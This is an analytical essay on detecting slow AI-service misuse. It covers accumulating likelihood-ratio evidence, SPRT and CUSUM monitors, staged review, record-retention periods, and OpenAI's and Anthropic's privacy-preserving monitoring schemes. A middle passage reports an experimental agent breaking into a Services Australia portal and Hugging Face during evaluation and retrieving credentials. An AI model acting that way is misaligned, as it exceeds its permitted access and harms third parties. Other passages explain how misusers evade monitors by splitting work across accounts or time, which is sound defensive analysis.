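The natural logarithm of a ratio can be treated as a number of units of evidence. A ratio of 2 adds about 0.7 units, a ratio of 1 adds nothing, and a ratio of 0.5 subtracts about 0.7.

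*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that gradually become unsafe although no single turn crosses the alarm threshold. Averaging the units instead of adding them would hide this build-up. If ten requests are worth 0.7 units each and another 990 are worth nothing, the total is 7 units but the average is 0.007.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) recommends adding up signals for this reason, but it describes each new piece of evidence as raising suspicion. That is wrong for likelihood ratios, which can also lower suspicion. If a monitor's suspicion could only rise, it would eventually flag anyone who used the service enough.

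### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one account in a million involves misuse. To reach even odds, the ratios must multiply to about a million, so their natural logs must add up to about 13.8 units.

Suppose also that a misuser's relevant requests average 0.2 units each, including those that suggest ordinary use. This is weak evidence, because a misuser is only about 22% more likely than an ordinary user to make a request worth 0.2 units.

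| Pattern of requests | Evidence per account per day | Days to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two a day from one account | 0.4 units | 35 |
| One every two days from one account | 0.1 units | 138 |
| Two a day, spread evenly over four unlinked accounts | 0.1 units | 138 |

If the provider doesn't link the four accounts, evidence against each one builds as slowly as it would against a single misuser working at a quarter of the pace. On day 35, each account has only about 3.5 units of evidence, which puts the odds of misuse at roughly 1 to 32,000. If the provider links the accounts that day, it can add their totals and reach even odds.

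Half of the accounts that reach even odds are harmless. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the provider needs another 4.6 units, which takes until day 46 at the faster pace and day 184 at the slower one.

Totals would also vary between misusers. If the evidence from each request follows a bell curve with an average of 0.2 units, about two-thirds of misusers working at the faster pace would have totals between 9 and 19 units after 35 days.

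### Deciding when to raise an alarm

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the sequential probability ratio test, which checks the running total after every observation. The monitor classifies the account as misusing the system if the total rises above an upper threshold, and as harmless if it falls below a lower one. Otherwise, monitoring continues.

The thresholds depend on how many mistakes the provider will accept. If α is the acceptable share of harmless accounts to flag and β the acceptable share of misusers to miss, the thresholds are approximately:

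upper = ln((1 − β) ÷ α)

lower = ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

With α at one in a million and β at 10%, they are 13.7 and −2.3 units.

A monitor can check an account after every request and still limit the chance that a harmless user ever crosses the upper threshold by bad luck. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), which uses likelihood ratios to audit AI providers, explains why. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the product of the ratios reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however many observations follow. With α at one in a million, on average at most one harmless account in a million would ever trigger an alarm, provided the ratios are right.

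In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) used the test to identify scanners, computers that probe a network for weak points, after only four or five connection attempts. Scanners often try addresses where nothing is running, so their connections usually fail. If scanners fail 80% of the time and ordinary visitors 20%, each failure multiplies the odds that a computer is a scanner by four, and five in a row multiply them by 1,024.

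The method counts attempts, not elapsed time, so slowing down does not by itself help a scanner. Jung and colleagues contrast it with older systems that counted connections within a fixed time window and could be evaded by leaving longer gaps between connections.

AI misuse is much harder to detect this way. At one of the study's two sites, about 39% of the outside computers were already known to be bad, while the example above assumes one bad account in a million. Each failed connection was also far stronger evidence than a request worth 0.2 units. The method assessed each network address separately, so it was not meant to detect scans spread over many addresses.

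### CUSUM and accounts that change

Wald's test suits an account that has been misused from the start. But a thief may take over an honest customer's account, or an ordinary user may turn to misuse after a year. The test would probably have cleared such an account long before the misuse began. If each ordinary request lowers the score by 0.2 units, a dozen are enough to cross the lower threshold.

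Removing the lower threshold creates a different problem, because the account's total would fall to −40 after 200 ordinary requests. A thief who then added 0.4 units a day would need about 135 days to reach 13.8, instead of about 35 from zero.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. His method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), never lets the total fall below zero:

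new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln of the new likelihood ratio)

The honest customer's requests keep the total near zero, so the thief starts without the 40-unit advantage. Bourazas explains in lecture slides that a chart using only the latest observation works well for large, sudden changes, but a running total detects small, persistent ones much faster. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) equivalently describes the CUSUM total as the strongest evidence for a change over all possible starting points.

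Restarting from zero means that a harmless account that stays active long enough will eventually cause a false alarm. The threshold controls how often this happens. If requests are independent and their ratios are correct, a threshold of 13.8 units keeps false alarms at least a million requests apart on average. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still have about 100 false alarms daily.

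Real monitors usually produce a risk score between 0 and 1 rather than a likelihood ratio. *SafeDream* (2026) converts each score r in a conversation to ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), subtracts the average for harmless conversations and feeds the result into CUSUM. If the total is in a "gray zone", high but below the alarm threshold, the system looks more closely.

A running total could work over a short conversation but fail over months if the monitor subtracts only the harmless average from each score. An ordinary user's scores are then as likely to push the total up as down, and because the total can't go below zero, it tends to climb by chance. If scores typically varied by 0.63 units from one request to the next, an ordinary account's total would average about 16 after 1,000 requests. The monitor has to subtract more than the harmless average, or estimate real likelihood ratios from known misuse and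 ordinary traffic. Those estimates are difficult for slow misuse because providers have few confirmed examples to learn from.

### Keeping a number instead of the text

A running total needs very little storage. If an account's total is 6.2 and a new request is worth 0.2, the monitor stores 6.4 and can delete the request. It can continue for years without keeping any of the text. If the provider later links two accounts, it can add their totals.

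Chivers, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Knowing Who to Watch*, used this approach to find patient attackers inside an organisation. They kept one long-term score for each person or machine instead of a history of security alerts. Each alert changed the score of every person or machine that might have caused it. The size of the change depended on how likely the alert was to be a real attack and how many possible sources it had. An alert that could have come from any of 33 machines added roughly a thirtieth as much to each one's score as an alert from a single known machine.

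A test of the method simulated a network of 3,000 machines, where innocent mistakes caused about 150 false alerts a minute. Two hidden attackers each caused one alert every ten minutes. Of about 1.5 million alerts in all, only about 11 could be traced to one attacker's own machine. Both attackers still ended with clearly higher scores than their neighbours.

Simply counting alerts failed on the same data. It gave the highest scores to machines in the largest groups, because those groups made the most innocent mistakes. An AI provider that counted suspicious requests for each account could make the same error with a university or a reseller. In one respect, the simulated attackers were easier to detect than real misuse, because each caused alerts at twice the rate of an innocent machine.

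### Requests that mean more together

A stored total doesn't record which requests a user made, so it loses any connection between them. Suppose every diploma forger asks both how to match the paper of an old certificate (request A) and what a certain university's seal looked like in a certain year (request B). Of ordinary users, 1% make request A, perhaps because they restore documents, and 1% make request B, perhaps because they study family history. Only one in a million makes both.

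Each request has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. Multiplying the two ratios gives 10,000, or 9.2 units. But the correct ratio for the pair is 1 ÷ 0.000001, or a million, which is 13.8 units. If one account in a million belongs to a forger, multiplying the separate ratios gives odds of 1 to 100 that this account does, while the correct ratio for the pair gives even odds.

The monitor can use the joint ratio only if it has a record, when request B arrives, that the same user already made request A. A total isn't enough, because 9.2 units could also have come from 46 unrelated requests worth 0.2 each. The monitor needs either the text of earlier requests or a summary detailed enough to include request A.

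Such a summary can be small, like the list of components that Isak and Dressman keep for each user. Experts decide in advance which components each kind of attack needs, and the monitor flags a user who has obtained a large enough share of them. Asking for the same component again doesn't increase that share, though it could inflate a running total.

The monitor that used a list of components caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for one that judged each session separately. A third monitor, which kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, caught 72.0%. Using information from other sessions clearly helped, but the list of components did only slightly better than the selected messages.

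If half the test cases were attacks, the component list's accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless cases. A flag would then add about 3 units of evidence, far short of the 13.8 needed at a base rate of one in a million.

A list of components also works only for attacks that somebody has thought of. If investigators discover next year that request A was an early sign of forgery, they can reread stored text and give the request a new weight. They can't correct a total that counted the request as zero, or a list that had no entry for it. When a provider chooses how long to keep records, joint evidence and later reinterpretation are therefore the reasons to keep content or a rich summary, since tracking slow accumulation alone requires only a number.

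### Follow-up questions and specialists

People's requests are rarely independent. Someone who asks one question about poisons will probably ask several more, whether they are writing a crime novel or planning a murder. If a monitor adds 0.2 units for each question, a novelist who asks 70 questions reaches 14 units and looks more likely than not to be a misuser.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends treating a series of exchanges with a model as a dependent process, because each prompt can depend on earlier answers. Likelihood ratios can still be added if each one takes account of everything the user has already asked. The novelist's seventieth question about poisons would then add almost no evidence, because anyone who had asked the first 69 would be likely to ask it. But the monitor needs some memory of those questions to calculate this.

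A cruder solution, suggested by Chivers and colleagues, is to treat a chain of closely connected actions as a single event and give it a higher probability of being an attack. A provider could similarly count a day's questions on one topic as one piece of evidence. This would reduce false alarms, but the provider might no longer be able to tell idle curiosity from a day of persistent troubleshooting.

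A deeper problem is that adding up signals can't distinguish misusers from legitimate specialists who make the same requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a toxicologist whose requests look exactly like a poisoner's, and one in a million belongs to a poisoner. There are then 100 such toxicologists for every poisoner, so however many questions about poisons a user asks, the odds of misuse can't rise above 1 to 100.

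Evidence from the topic alone is therefore worth at most ln(10,000), or 9.2 units. A monitor that adds 0.4 units a day passes this limit after 23 days and reaches 13.8 after 35. It would do so for the poisoner and for every toxicologist working at the same pace, and waiting longer would only increase the error.

To get past the limit, the provider needs evidence that separates poisoners from toxicologists, such as a link to a banned account or a combination of requests that toxicologists rarely make. It also has to decide which activities to allow. Jung and colleagues faced a similar question about search engines, some of which scan networks to find websites. They concluded that each site has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether such scanning is harmless.

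### False alarms and staged review

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is what limits how well an intrusion detection system can perform. Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people still did not clearly understand how low that rate has to be.

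At one setting, Brown and colleagues' cross-session monitor wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, ten million harmless conversations would produce 147,000 false flags. If one conversation in a million were misuse, there would be about ten harmful conversations alongside them. Even if the monitor caught all ten, only about one flag in 15,000 would be correct.

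A flag with a 1.47% false positive rate adds at most ln(1 ÷ 0.0147), or about 4.2, units of evidence. If four flags on one account were independent, they would be enough to make misuse more likely than not. But the same harmless habit may have caused all four, as it would with the toxicologist.

People could not review this many flags. At five minutes each, 147,000 flags would take about 12,000 hours. If the ten million conversations were one day's traffic, the provider would need roughly 1,500 reviewers working full days.

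Providers can reduce this work by reviewing in stages, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does. Suppose a provider uses a score that takes little compute to select 1% of ten million conversations. A language model then reads those alongside related requests and selects 1% of them for people to review. The model would read 100,000 conversations and people would read 1,000, which would take ten reviewers about a day.

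Each stage also misses some real misuse. If both automated stages kept 90% of the harmful cases they received, only 81% would reach a person. A later stage helps most when it has new evidence, such as the account's history, because a second model that rereads the same text may well repeat the first model's mistakes. Brown and colleagues' 1.47% rate already included a review by a language model, so a provider that found it too high would need a better review or a stricter threshold, not just another model reading the same requests.

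The response to an alarm should depend on how strong the evidence is. Chivers and colleagues used their scores only to decide whom to investigate more closely. Xie lists possible responses, including an audit, human review and suspending a particular feature. If an account is as likely as not to be misusing the system, the provider has good reason to read its requests but not to ban its owner.

The result of a review is evidence too. If a reviewer confirms that a user is a toxicologist, the provider should lower that account's total and stop counting ordinary toxicology questions against it. Otherwise the same work will trigger another alarm a few weeks later, and another reviewer will have to clear the same person.

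## Choosing how long to keep records

In defending its 30-day rule, Anthropic argues only for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" and not for that number in particular, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. A provider can do better by starting from the misuse it wants to catch:

1. Describe the misuse narrowly. "One person forging diplomas with a chatbot's help" is specific enough to plan for, but "abuse" is not.
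2. Estimate how long such a project takes, including the slow ones.
3. Decide whether the evidence is separate, so that a running total is enough, or joint, so that the provider must still have the first request, or a good summary of it, when the last one arrives.
4. Add the likely delay before anyone looks back.
5. Set a period for each kind of record.

### When requests mean something only together

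Take the forger whose question about the paper of an old certificate means little until the same user asks about a particular university's seal. Suppose the project lasts D days, the provider keeps content for W days, and the forger makes n such telling requests at random times. The chance that the provider still has the first request when the last one arrives is:

n·w^(n−1) − (n−1)·w^n, where w = W/D and W is no longer than D

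This can happen in two ways. In one, the first request comes with more than W days of the project left, and all the others follow within W days. The chance that this happens with a particular request first is (1 − w)·w^(n−1). Any of the n requests could be first, so the total chance for this case is n·(1 − w)·w^(n−1). In the other, every request falls in the last W days, which has a chance of w^n. Adding the two chances gives the formula.

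The amateur with one free evening a week would need about 270 days to match the laboratory trial's 39 sessions. With 30 days of storage, w is 1/9, so the chance of having two requests in storage together is 2/9 − 1/81, or 21%.

| Length of project | Telling requests | 30 days of content | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Two | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 270 days | Two | 21% | 56% | 89% | 100% |
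| 270 days | Three | 3% | 26% | 74% | 100% |
| 540 days | Two | 11% | 31% | 56% | 89% |

If a monitor needs to see two requests from a 270-day project together, keeping content for 90 days instead of 30 raises the chance that it can by 35 percentage points. Extending that to 180 days adds almost as much, but going from 180 to 270 days adds only 11 points. If the monitor needs three requests, keeping content for 30 days is nearly useless.

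These are only the chances that the evidence is available. To catch anyone, the provider must also have linked the requests to one user, and the monitor must recognise the combination.

The formula also assumes that the monitor needs all n requests. If the forger makes five telling requests over 270 days and any two are enough to identify the misuse, the chance that at least two fall within 30 days of each other is 1 − (1 − 4w)^5, or 95%. Catching a misuser who leaves many clues therefore takes much less storage than catching one who leaves exactly two.

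Real users also tend to make their requests in bursts rather than at random times, which usually helps the provider. If there is an even chance that the forger asks both questions in the same busy week, the 21% figure for 30 days rises to 60%.

Bursts can also make detection harder if each one belongs to a different stage of the work. Suppose the forger asks about paper during the first 90 days and about the seal during the last 90. The questions are at least 90 days apart, so records kept for 30 or 90 days would never hold both at once, and records kept for 180 days would do so only half the time. A project could follow this pattern if it begins with a burst of planning and ends with practical problems months later, as a biological one might.

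Longer storage also produces more coincidences. Some harmless users will ask about both old paper and university seals within a year. If they ask at random times, 30 days of storage would link the two questions for 16% of them, and 365 days would link them for all. Moving from 30 to 365 days would catch nearly five times as many pairs from forgers who spread their questions over 270 days, but more than six times as many innocent pairs. The monitor would find more misuse, but each match would be slightly weaker evidence of it.

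### When the lead arrives months later

For live monitoring, the provider has to keep the first request only until the final one arrives. An investigator who starts after the project has ended needs records to be kept longer. If a tip, an arrest or a news report comes L days after the project ends, the provider still has records of only the project's last W − L days. The chance that all n telling requests fall in those days is ((W − L)/D)^n.

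If an investigation starts 60 days after a 270-day project ends, a provider that keeps content for 90 days has only the project's last 30 days. The chance that these include both of the forger's requests is about 1%, compared with 56% for a live monitor with the same storage. Keeping content for 180 days raises the investigator's chance to 20%. To recover the whole project, the provider would need to keep content for 330 days.

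The Medicare breach of 2026 is an unusually precise example of such a delay. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to 19 June.

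OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed older activity after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

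If OpenAI had kept these records for only 30 days, it would have deleted them on 19 July, more than three weeks before the date by which it had documented the breach. Keeping them for 60 days would have been long enough for the discovery, but OpenAI would have deleted them before it told anyone, unless somebody had set them aside. The victim needs records too, and an agency that kept server logs for 90 days would have lost its 19 June logs on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw.

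First accounts can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its later statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Correcting the first account probably required records from June, either OpenAI's or the agency's. On 25 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026) reported that the company was still trying to establish how far its agents' activity had gone.

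The case is a limited guide to how long to keep customer records. No customer was involved, so OpenAI's 30-day rule for API logs didn't apply, and records of a company's own test runs raise fewer privacy problems than other people's conversations. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. A provider that detects misuse sooner doesn't need to keep records as long, so if OpenAI is right, it would need only hours of records for the same breach today, not months.

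Some delays are outside the provider's control, though. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's first account. A provider that deleted even flagged conversations after 30 days would have had no conversations left to show the police or the court why it had closed that account.

### What other fields do

Network security has the best figures on how long intruders go unnoticed. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures dwell time, the number of days between an intruder getting in and being detected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Espionage cases had a median of 122 days, and so did cases of North Korean workers hired under false identities. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (Mandiant, 2026) gives an average of 393 days for intrusions that used a hidden program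 called BRICKSTORM.

In half of the espionage cases, the intruder had been inside for more than four months, so 90 days of logs would not have reached back to the start. A company that looked only at the overall median might think 30 days was more than enough. Mandiant recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days because of these longer intrusions. Its parent company sells cloud storage and could profit from this advice, but the espionage figures support it.

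The delay in detecting an intrusion also depends on who notices it. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), the median delay was about nine days when the victim detected the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider reported it. Delays have also fallen sharply over time. TechTarget's *News brief* gives Mandiant's median from about 15 years ago as 416 days, and attributes the fall partly to better monitoring and partly to criminals who demand a ransom quickly. A retention period based on old delays can therefore become far too long.

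The comparison fails in two ways. First, an intruder often leaves programs or altered files on the victim's machines, which investigators can find after the logs are gone, but a chatbot user who stops asking questions may leave the provider nothing to examine except its own records. Second, Mandiant's recommendation is mainly about investigating how an intruder got in and what they reached, so it gives little reason to think that a live monitor needs a year of text.

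The US government tried long retention and then retreated from it. After the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached federal agencies through a supplier's software updates, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *M-21-31*, a memorandum on the logs agencies must keep. *M-21-31* called information from logs "invaluable" for detecting and investigating attacks. For priority logs, it set a baseline of 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper "cold" storage, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

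OMB rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026. Its replacement, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), says that keeping vast quantities of logs without clear utility was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Detection software can use searchable logs immediately, but someone may first have to restore retrievable logs from an archive. The memorandum is not entirely consistent, because its scoring table requires only three months of searchable logs at the level agencies must reach within 320 days.

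The distinction is useful for AI providers because live monitors need searchable records, while investigators can wait a day for an archive. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says in guidance quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) that "retention alone is not enough" if staff can't search the right data in time.

The six- and twelve-month periods can't simply be reused for prompts. Federal logs mostly record who signed in, which machines connected and what changed on the government's own systems. Prompts are far more personal, so keeping them for an extra month harms privacy more than keeping those logs does.

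US rules require banks to keep most records for much longer, five years, which gives police and prosecutors time to trace money long after a payment. Banks also face a form of decomposition called structuring, in which a customer splits a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report to the government. To counter it, banks must add up each customer's cash transactions within a business day. Together, these rules combine a one-day observation window with a five-year retention period, though banks also look for patterns over longer periods.

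An AI provider can't simply copy this. A bank has to verify who its customers are, so it can usually tell whose deposits to add up. There is also no obvious way to add up two questions about paper and seals, as there is with cash amounts. And a list of payments, though revealing, contains much less about a person than years of conversations.

Companies that make DNA to order deal with the closest equivalent to joint evidence. They compare orders with known dangerous sequences, and a buyer might try to evade this check by ordering a sequence in separate pieces. US health department guidance from 2010 recommended keeping order records for at least eight years, to match the time limit for prosecuting terrorism offences. A supplier can check mechanically whether two pieces belong to the same sequence, but an AI provider has no such test for whether two conversations belong together, and it handles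 far more conversations than a supplier handles orders.

Keeping records longer also doesn't help suppliers connect orders that a buyer has split between them. If a buyer sends each of two pieces to one of two suppliers at random, the pieces end up at different suppliers half the time, and then neither supplier has a record of both, however long it keeps its orders. Likewise, if the forger chose at random between two AI providers for each question, every percentage for two requests in the earlier table would fall by half. Sharing a warning might then help more than storing records for another year.

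### A tiered scheme

Since different records serve different purposes, a provider can delete most text early and keep smaller or more suspicious records for longer. The periods below illustrate this for a provider's most capable models and are not any company's policy.

| Record | Period | Main use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of all sessions | 30 days | Joining recent requests; investigating quick attacks | Exposes everyone's conversations |
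| Content flagged as possible misuse | 1 year, or longer for an open case | Late tips, arrests and appeals | Exposes users whom the monitor flagged wrongly |
| Short list of sensitive components each user has obtained | 1 year | Joint evidence in slow projects | Misses anything nobody thought to list |
| Scores and identifiers of banned accounts | 2 years | Running totals; recognising people who return | Hard to challenge once the text has gone |

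Keeping flagged content longer does little for joint evidence if the first request looks harmless. In the 270-day example, the provider has both requests together if they fall within 30 days of each other, or if it flagged the first one and so kept it. If f is the chance of flagging the first request, the chance of having both is 21% + f × 79%. Flagging half of such requests raises that chance to 60%. But if the forger's question looks like any other and the classifier flags 1% of harmless-looking questions, the chance is 22%, compared with 21% if the provider deletes everything after 30 days.

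The list of components fills this gap. If it recorded the forger's first request 90% of the time, the total would be 92%, without anyone keeping the conversation. Embeddings could also help detect misuse that nobody thought to list, because software could search them for patterns discovered later. But they are less private than they look, since researchers have recovered short texts almost word for word from their embeddings.

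A provider that keeps a score after deleting the scored text also needs to keep some explanation of the score. CISA's guidance treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not as an authoritative record. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA tells agencies to record enough "to support review, reproduction, and challenge of the result". For an AI provider, that could mean storing the classifier's version, the date and a one-line reason with each score. Without the text, a provider might use an old score to decide whom to review, but not as grounds for a ban.

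Disk space is a minor part of the cost. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, averaging 50 kilobytes of text each. Thirty days of content would take 1.5 terabytes, and a year would take about 18, which fits on one large hard drive. Long agent sessions can be hundreds of times bigger, but storing them would still cost little compared with running the models. Metz reports that Anthropic expects the storage fees customers pay under its new system to be "immaterial" compared with their other cloud costs.

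Reading the records takes more computation than storing them. At roughly four characters per token, a model that reread a year of those sessions would process about 4.6 trillion tokens, compared with 375 billion for 30 days. The provider would need a search that uses less computation to choose what the model reads.

The biggest downside is for users. If that provider kept everything for a year, it would hold 365 million conversations at any time, compared with about 33 million under the tiered scheme if it flagged 1%.

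### Evidence for 30, 90 or 365 days

A provider could measure how much a longer retention period improves detection by replaying confirmed cases. It would hide everything older than 30 days from its monitor, count the cases the monitor still caught, and repeat the test with 90 and 365 days at the same false positive rate. A provider that has always deleted content after 30 days has no older text to test with. It could have its own staff act out slow misuse projects over many months, or keep a sample of content longer with users' consent.

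Keeping records for thirty days would be justified if misusers usually left several revealing requests close together, so that the replay caught nearly as many cases with thirty days of records as with more. The published campaigns suggest this is true of hacking, fraud and bulk copying. They provide little evidence about quiet projects, which providers may have missed.

To justify keeping all content for 90 days, a provider would need to show that revealing requests often come one to three months apart, or that useful leads about users it never flagged often arrive in that time. The Medicare case supports keeping records of a company's own agents for at least 90 days, since those records raise few privacy concerns, but one such case doesn't justify keeping every customer's conversations that long.

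Keeping all content for a year would need much stronger evidence. The provider would have to show that serious projects produce only a few revealing requests spread over many months, that neither flags nor a list of components would preserve those requests, and that a monitor could distinguish them from the more numerous innocent coincidences. Such evidence is most likely to come from slow biological work. Even then, it would justify keeping a year of content only for the models and subjects involved, such as virology questions to a model that could help someone make a weapon.

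## Monitoring across time when the provider cannot read the records

Some businesses won't let a provider's staff read their conversations, so a choice between 30 and 90 days of storage doesn't help them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) let software compare such a business's sessions over time. Both alert the provider when software finds something suspicious but don't show its staff the conversation, which makes it harder for staff to judge whether the software is right.

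### Clio and the use of summaries

Anthropic had already built Clio, a system for studying conversations without reading them, which it described in December 2024. Claude noted the topic of each conversation, and Clio grouped similar conversations by their embeddings. Claude then wrote a title and description for each group, leaving out private details, and analysts read those. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

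Clio discarded very small groups, because a description of three people's conversations might identify one of them. This also made Clio poorly suited to finding one person with an unusual project, whose conversations might never form a large enough group.

Anthropic later used Clio to study how people use Claude at work, and it adopted a related summarising method to monitor agents that operate computers. In all these cases, Anthropic itself held the conversation records.

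### How Private Safety Processing works

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of what PSP should catch: several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. According to OpenAI's August announcement, the system works in five steps:

1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing automated checks assess it separately.
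2. The prompt and response go into storage. ZDR customers provide the storage themselves. In a second version, OpenAI stores the content and the customer controls the encryption keys, of which OpenAI's staff have no copy.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
4. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity.
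5. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the content to explain it or appeal.

A signal this small can't carry the text of a conversation. If OpenAI used 16 categories and four severity levels, a signal could take 64 forms, or 6 bits of information, while a 50-kilobyte conversation takes up 400,000 bits. But even 6 bits can be sensitive if they indicate to OpenAI that a named company may be working on a biological weapon.

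OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation now refers readers to that paper and to a separate guide for ZDR customers, who must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. Neither the documentation nor the August announcement defines "related" interactions or gives the length of the observation window.

The documentation doesn't specify who has the keys to Private Retention, the encrypted storage that OpenAI can impose in place of ZDR. People can review the content if the law requires it, so there must be some way to decrypt it.

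How much content OpenAI keeps under Private Retention is also unclear. One passage refers to customer content in general, and another to "flagged content and a sample of requests". If OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests, it would have both parts of a task split across two such requests only 1% of the time.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS gives the customer more to set up and more to do when an alert arrives:

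1. The customer creates storage with Amazon or Google and sets the encryption keys, access policies and audit logs.
2. When someone uses Claude, Anthropic's real-time safeguards check the request as before.
3. The system writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. According to Exame, the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The 30-day rule for Mythos and Fable models applies to these records.
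4. Software scans the stored records for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological capabilities, or signs of stolen credentials.
5. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of flagged transcripts among its contents.
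6. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case from its storage or through an API, investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and other metadata about the monitoring.

Anthropic doesn't always run the monitoring. Help Net Security reports that Amazon runs the safeguards for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and Google runs them for the version of Claude it manages. In both cases, all the data stays within the cloud company's environment. It is unclear whether Anthropic receives the same alerts from these services as from its own platform.

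Metz says the scans are occasional and last 15 minutes, but does not say how often they run. If the software ran one scan a day, a four-hour attack would end before the next scan about five times in six. The real-time safeguards would still check each request, but could not compare it with the other requests.

The length of the observation window is also uncertain. Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic had not said how long its "rolling window" was. With 30 days of storage, the window can be no longer than 30 days, but it could be shorter. If each scan covered only the latest seven days, it would have at most a 5% chance of including both revealing requests from the diploma forger's 270-day project, compared with 21% if it covered all 30.

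EFS doesn't cover every use of Claude. According to Anthropic's API documentation, the company refuses new batch jobs from EFS customers and won't run its hosted agents for them. It may still accept requests that use other uncovered features, such as file uploads and code execution, and it handles that data under its ordinary retention rules. A law firm could therefore pay for storage under its own keys and still leave a client's file with Anthropic because one developer used a feature that EFS doesn't cover.

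### Confidential computing and private inference

A monitor can't search encrypted text until software decrypts it, and whoever controls the computer could normally read it then. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the software in an isolated part of the computer's memory. The processor encrypts that memory, so even the company that operates the machine can't read it. Before releasing the decryption key, the customer can ask for remote attestation, a statement signed by the processor that identifies which software is running. If it isn't the version the customer approved, the customer withholds the key.

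The customer still has to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove that it is safe, so someone has to inspect it again after every update. This is a particular problem for misuse monitoring, which providers need to update as new threats appear. If a customer takes a month to approve each update, the new version starts running at least a month late.

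Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, presents confidential computing and remote attestation in *Improving Safety with Privacy* as ways to run strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's September announcement don't mention whether PSP and EFS, respectively, use confidential computing.

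Private inference would extend this protection to the model's processing. With ordinary ZDR, the provider's computers process readable prompts and then discard them. Metz reports that OpenAI is running an early trial of a system that would hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing.

Any check for misuse would then have to run inside the protected environment and send out only its result. Without such a check, OpenAI would know who the customer was and how much it used the model, but not what it asked. Adding the check would give private inference much the same strengths and weaknesses as PSP.

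### Attacks that cross customers

The table compares both systems with ordinary storage, where the provider holds the records and approved staff can read them.

| | Provider holds readable records | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it link content from different customers? | Yes | No method described | No method described |
| Who confirms a flag? | Provider's reviewers | Customer's security team | Customer can investigate; OpenAI can act on the signal alone |
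| What if the customer is the misuser or ignores the alert? | Provider can read the records and act | Anthropic has an alert but no text | OpenAI can take action or withdraw ZDR |
| Can someone reread old records? | Yes, until deletion | Software might; provider's staff can't | Software might; provider's staff can't |

Anthropic said it stores records because it needs to compare them "across time and accounts". EFS can compare records across the accounts of one company, such as a bank with thousands of employees. But each customer has its own storage and keys, and Anthropic has not described a way to search several customers' records together.

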